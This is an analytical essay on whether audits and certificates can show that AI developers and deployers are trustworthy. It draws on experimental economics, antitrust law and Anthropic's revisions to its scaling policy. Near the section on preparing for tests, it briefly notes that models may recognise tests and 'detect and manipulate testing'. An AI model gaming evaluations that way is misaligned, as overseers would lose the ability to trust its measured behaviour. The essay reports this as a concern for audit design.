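Developers that trust each other still face antitrust risk if they agree to slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. They could see a pact to delay new models as such an agreement, and safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from unsafe engineering.

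Courts are more open to shared safety standards and joint research, and generally weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. A developer can also slow down on its own. If an independent auditor reported publicly whether each developer kept its own commitments, rivals could respond to each other's conduct without negotiating. This would still carry some legal risk, because a developer that publicly offers to slow down if others do might appear to be inviting them to collude. The auditor could avoid passing developers' detailed plans to competitors by reporting only whether each developer complied.

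A government could instead impose the same limits on every developer, so they wouldn't need an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect such intervention mainly to protect the profits of established firms. This concern is reasonable even if the danger is real, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms generally earn more by pacing together than by racing when the risk is high enough for pacing to last. A firm's willingness to slow down therefore doesn't show that it cares about anyone else's safety.

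## How firms' incentives differ from those of experimental subjects

Most of the evidence that verified types change behaviour comes from individuals who played for small sums under rules an experimenter had set. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, give reasons to doubt that such choices predict behaviour elsewhere. In their model, a person weighs money against morality:

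U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here a is the action, v the amount at stake, n the strength of social norms against the action, and s how closely others are watching. W is the value of the money, and M is the moral cost or benefit.

Suppose a seller puts the moral cost of cheating a customer at $30 when others are watching and $10 when nobody is. If cheating would bring in $20, the seller is honest when watched and cheats otherwise. If it would bring in $100, the seller cheats either way. An auditor who saw only deals where cheating would bring in $20 would find nothing wrong. A label helps a relying party only if the conduct the auditor saw predicts later conduct. But Levitt and List cite research from 1928 in which the people who cheated in one situation were not the ones who cheated in another.

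### Card dealers at a show

In 2006, List tested experienced dealers in sports cards, whose value depends on small differences in condition that untrained buyers can't see. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, dealers supplied high-quality cards only if they thought a buyer could get them graded and might come back.

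Professional grading in effect labels trading cards, so laboratory games may understate how much labels matter. But although grading gave dealers a reason to supply good cards, it did not show which dealers would have supplied them anyway.

Levitt and List's article started a long debate about method. The main argument for laboratory games is that they give researchers control. De Oliveira and colleagues could tell some groups their members' types and withhold that information from others, which no ordinary market would have let them do. Such games can show that information about types affects cooperation, even if they are a poor guide to the size of the effect among firms.

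### Higher stakes

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Levitt and List cite a 2005 study in which raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median share given away from 40% to 20%, though the median gift still rose from $4 to $20. Another study found no noticeable difference between stakes of $10 and $40. In games that involve trust, one study found that higher stakes destroyed trust, while another found that fairness mattered at both low and high stakes. Higher stakes therefore probably make people somewhat less generous, but none of these sums is close to what an AI developer could gain by cutting corners.

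If the hospital's possible gain and loss grow in proportion, higher stakes don't change its reliance threshold, but they can still change its decision by reducing the share of vendors that are trustworthy. With the audit from the original hospital example, a label leads the hospital to buy when it otherwise wouldn't only if between 31% and 80% of vendors are trustworthy. If higher stakes cut the share from 85% to 50%, the hospital starts to need the label. If they cut it from 50% to 25%, even a labelled vendor is too unlikely to be trustworthy, and the hospital stops buying. Higher stakes also make it worthwhile for untrustworthy vendors to spend more on passing an audit.

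### Decisions made by groups

The subjects in the type experiments each decided alone, whereas a firm's conduct depends on many people and on who can overrule whom. If each of five managers has an independent 20% chance of favouring an unsafe release, the release has a 67% chance of going ahead when any one of them can order it, but only a 6% chance when at least three must agree. An audit that reports who can override a safety decision may therefore be more informative than one that assesses the managers' characters.

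Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must also approve.

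The people who run firms are not necessarily less trustworthy than students. In an experiment that Levitt and List describe, chief executives in Costa Rica were considerably more trusting and more trustworthy in a trust game than Costa Rican students. But the executives played as individuals, and the sums may have been too small for them to care about. Unlike an experimental subject, who is the same person before and after the test, a firm can also replace its managers after an audit.

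### Repeated dealings

Firms usually expect to deal with their customers again, and buyers in Bolton and colleagues' experiment bought far more often from a permanent partner than from strangers. A label should therefore matter less between established partners than in a start-up's first sale.

The effect of repetition isn't consistent across games, though. Levitt and List cite a review of 15 studies of public goods games that compared fixed groups with groups that changed every round. Six studies found more cooperation in the fixed groups, five found more in the changing groups, and four found no difference.

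Repetition also makes it harder to interpret the types that experiments assign to subjects. Levitt and List point out that subjects may bring habits from everyday life, where reputation matters, into a game the experimenter describes as a single encounter. Some apparently trustworthy subjects may be acting from habit. A firm with lawyers and accountants is more likely to notice when it has no future business to protect.

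### Harm to people outside the deal

In most of the games, only the players bear losses. Even in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a player's setback harms only that player. An AI system, by contrast, can harm people who had no part in the decision to build or buy it.

A label can then produce cooperation that leaves society worse off. The hospital gained 10 from a good sepsis tool and lost 40 from a bad one. Suppose a bad tool also causes patients a loss of 150 that the hospital doesn't bear. If the probability that the vendor is trustworthy is 0.9, buying still gains the hospital 5 on average, but the combined result for the hospital and its patients is 9 − 19 = −10. When patients' losses are included, buying produces a net gain on average only if that probability is above 0.95.

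Laboratory subjects may also be unusually considerate of others. Levitt and List describe a 2004 study in which students were very reluctant to impose costs on each other in a laboratory game, but students from the same population were not reluctant when the researchers took them to a real restaurant. Neither setting involved harm to the public, so applying the finding to AI developers is an inference.

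### Choosing the examiner and preparing for the test

Firms usually choose their own auditors, whereas the experimenters examined their subjects themselves. The field experiment in Gujarat is strong evidence that letting firms choose makes labels less reliable. Anthropic's February 2026 policy let the company choose the outside reviewers of its risk reports after consulting its board and the Trust. The policy excluded reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and advised against those who depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation. According to the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Trust has had to approve the choice since April.

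A firm can also grade itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to have an internal method that could get past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as outsiders' combined efforts. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared the goal met, so the result isn't a label, even if the claim is true.

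A firm that knows when an audit will take place can prepare for it. Levitt and List cite a 1994 dictator game in which 22 of 48 people (46%) gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions. When even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, 12 of 77 (16%) did. If everyone who gives that much in private would also do so under observation, about a third of the observed givers would have given that much in private. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result, but it fits with Hugh-Jones and Reinstein's finding that contributions predict less when people know others will judge them.

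AI developers also have the problem that a model may recognise a test, so even an honest developer could pass an audit it should fail. Anthropic's February policy acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### Developers and deployers

These differences affect developers and deployers unequally.

| | Developers of frontier models | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
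| Number | About a dozen with published safety frameworks | Thousands, including most US hospitals |
| Main commercial pressure | Rivals that may be only months behind | Customers that require a certificate |
| Who bears the losses | Possibly the general public | Mostly customers and patients |
| What can change after an audit | Policies, managers, models | The same, plus a model that someone else controls |

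*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, which makes 12 developers in all. With so few firms, those who rely on a label can study each firm, but they can learn little from experience about how accurate the label is. Suppose an auditor certifies all 12 developers and they all turn out to be trustworthy. At the 95% confidence level, that record is still consistent with as many as 22% of the auditor's certified firms being untrustworthy. A clean record with 1,000 deployers would lower that limit to 0.3%.

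Deployers mostly want certificates to win contracts, so the threat of losing one can discipline them even if contracts are all they care about. But a deployer may keep every promise it made to its certifier and still have its system become unsafe when the developer updates the underlying model. The certificate would be more useful if the developer had to announce updates and the deployer had to repeat its tests after each one.

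### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Defining a type as a lasting disposition suits an experiment that ends within hours or days, but a firm's disposition may change before its certificate expires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's 2023 public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Under that commitment, the company would pause training if a model's capabilities required stronger security than it had in place.

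Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy makes recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that the risks are contained.

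In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

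Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They report that another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

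Other critics see the rewrite as part of a pattern. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Mowshowitz, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin that also includes Anthropic's enormous computing deals and a draft bill that would override some state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of decisions made for the sake of safety that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model.

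It isn't clear that Anthropic's type changed. A footnote in the 2025 policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic may therefore have been a conditional cooperator all along, misunderstood by people who expected it to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Either way, an auditor could have correctly reported in 2025 that Anthropic was following its policy. A reader who took this to mean that it would pause in 2026 could still have been wrong, because the audit would have covered compliance with rules that the company could rewrite.

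The new conditions could make labels on rivals more important, since Anthropic now promises to delay some models if it has strong evidence about the safety of all its competitors. If each of four rivals has a label that implies a 90% chance that it is careful, and these chances are independent, the chance that all four are careful is only about 66%.

### Change in the other direction

A firm can also become more cautious than its policy requires. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even when neither of its two conditions applied. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that on 30 November the company delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was substantial when leading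 US companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

The delay is evidence of caution because it was costly, but outsiders can't easily tell how costly. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* notes that the delay followed the company's recent stock market listing, and that the shares were up 8% at the time. One day's price movement can have many causes, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. It does mean that a developer's financial incentives can change within weeks of an audit.

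### How quickly a certificate loses its value

Suppose a certified firm is trustworthy with probability 0.9, and 5% of trustworthy firms become untrustworthy each month. If no firm changes back, the probability that the firm is trustworthy after n months is 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Months since the audit | Probability that the firm is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
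| 6 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.49 |

The hospital, with its threshold of 0.8, should stop relying on the certificate in the third month. A more accurate audit would help little. Even if the auditor had been certain that the firm was trustworthy, the probability would fall below 0.8 in the fifth month. At this rate of change, frequent checks matter more than a thorough first audit.

For a certificate to remain good enough for a full year, no more than about 1% of trustworthy firms could change each month. For three years, the limit is about 0.3%. Nobody knows the real rate. Anthropic rewrote its policy 29 months after the first version, which would correspond to a rate of about 3% a month, but a single case can't establish a rate. Most of its policy revisions were much smaller than the rewrite. Anthropic made four more between February and July 2026 and described the first as mostly clarifications.

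If 5% of untrustworthy firms also become trustworthy each month, the probability that a firm is trustworthy declines more slowly. It still falls below 0.8 in the third month, but is 0.61 after a year instead of 0.49. The decline is faster for deployers if there is also a 5% chance each month that an update to the underlying model makes their product unsafe. The probability that the firm is trustworthy and its product still safe then falls from 0.9 to 0.73 after two months and 0.26 after a year.

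The table lists the direction in which each difference between firms and experimental subjects changes the value of a label.

| Difference | Effect on a label's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches most ordinary dealings | Raises it, if the label makes quality verifiable | Evidence from card dealers |
| Higher stakes | Raises it until too few firms are trustworthy, then lowers it | Mixed evidence from small stakes; argument for firms |
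| Groups decide | Raises or lowers it, depending on who can override a decision | Argument |
| Repeated dealings | Lowers it between established partners | Laboratory evidence, with mixed results |
| Harm to outsiders | Lowers it for the public, unless the standard counts that harm | Argument |
| The firm chooses its auditor | Lowers it | Field evidence from Gujarat |
| The firm can prepare for the test | Lowers it | Laboratory evidence, some of it disputed |
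| The firm's type can change | Lowers it as time passes | Argument and one ambiguous case |
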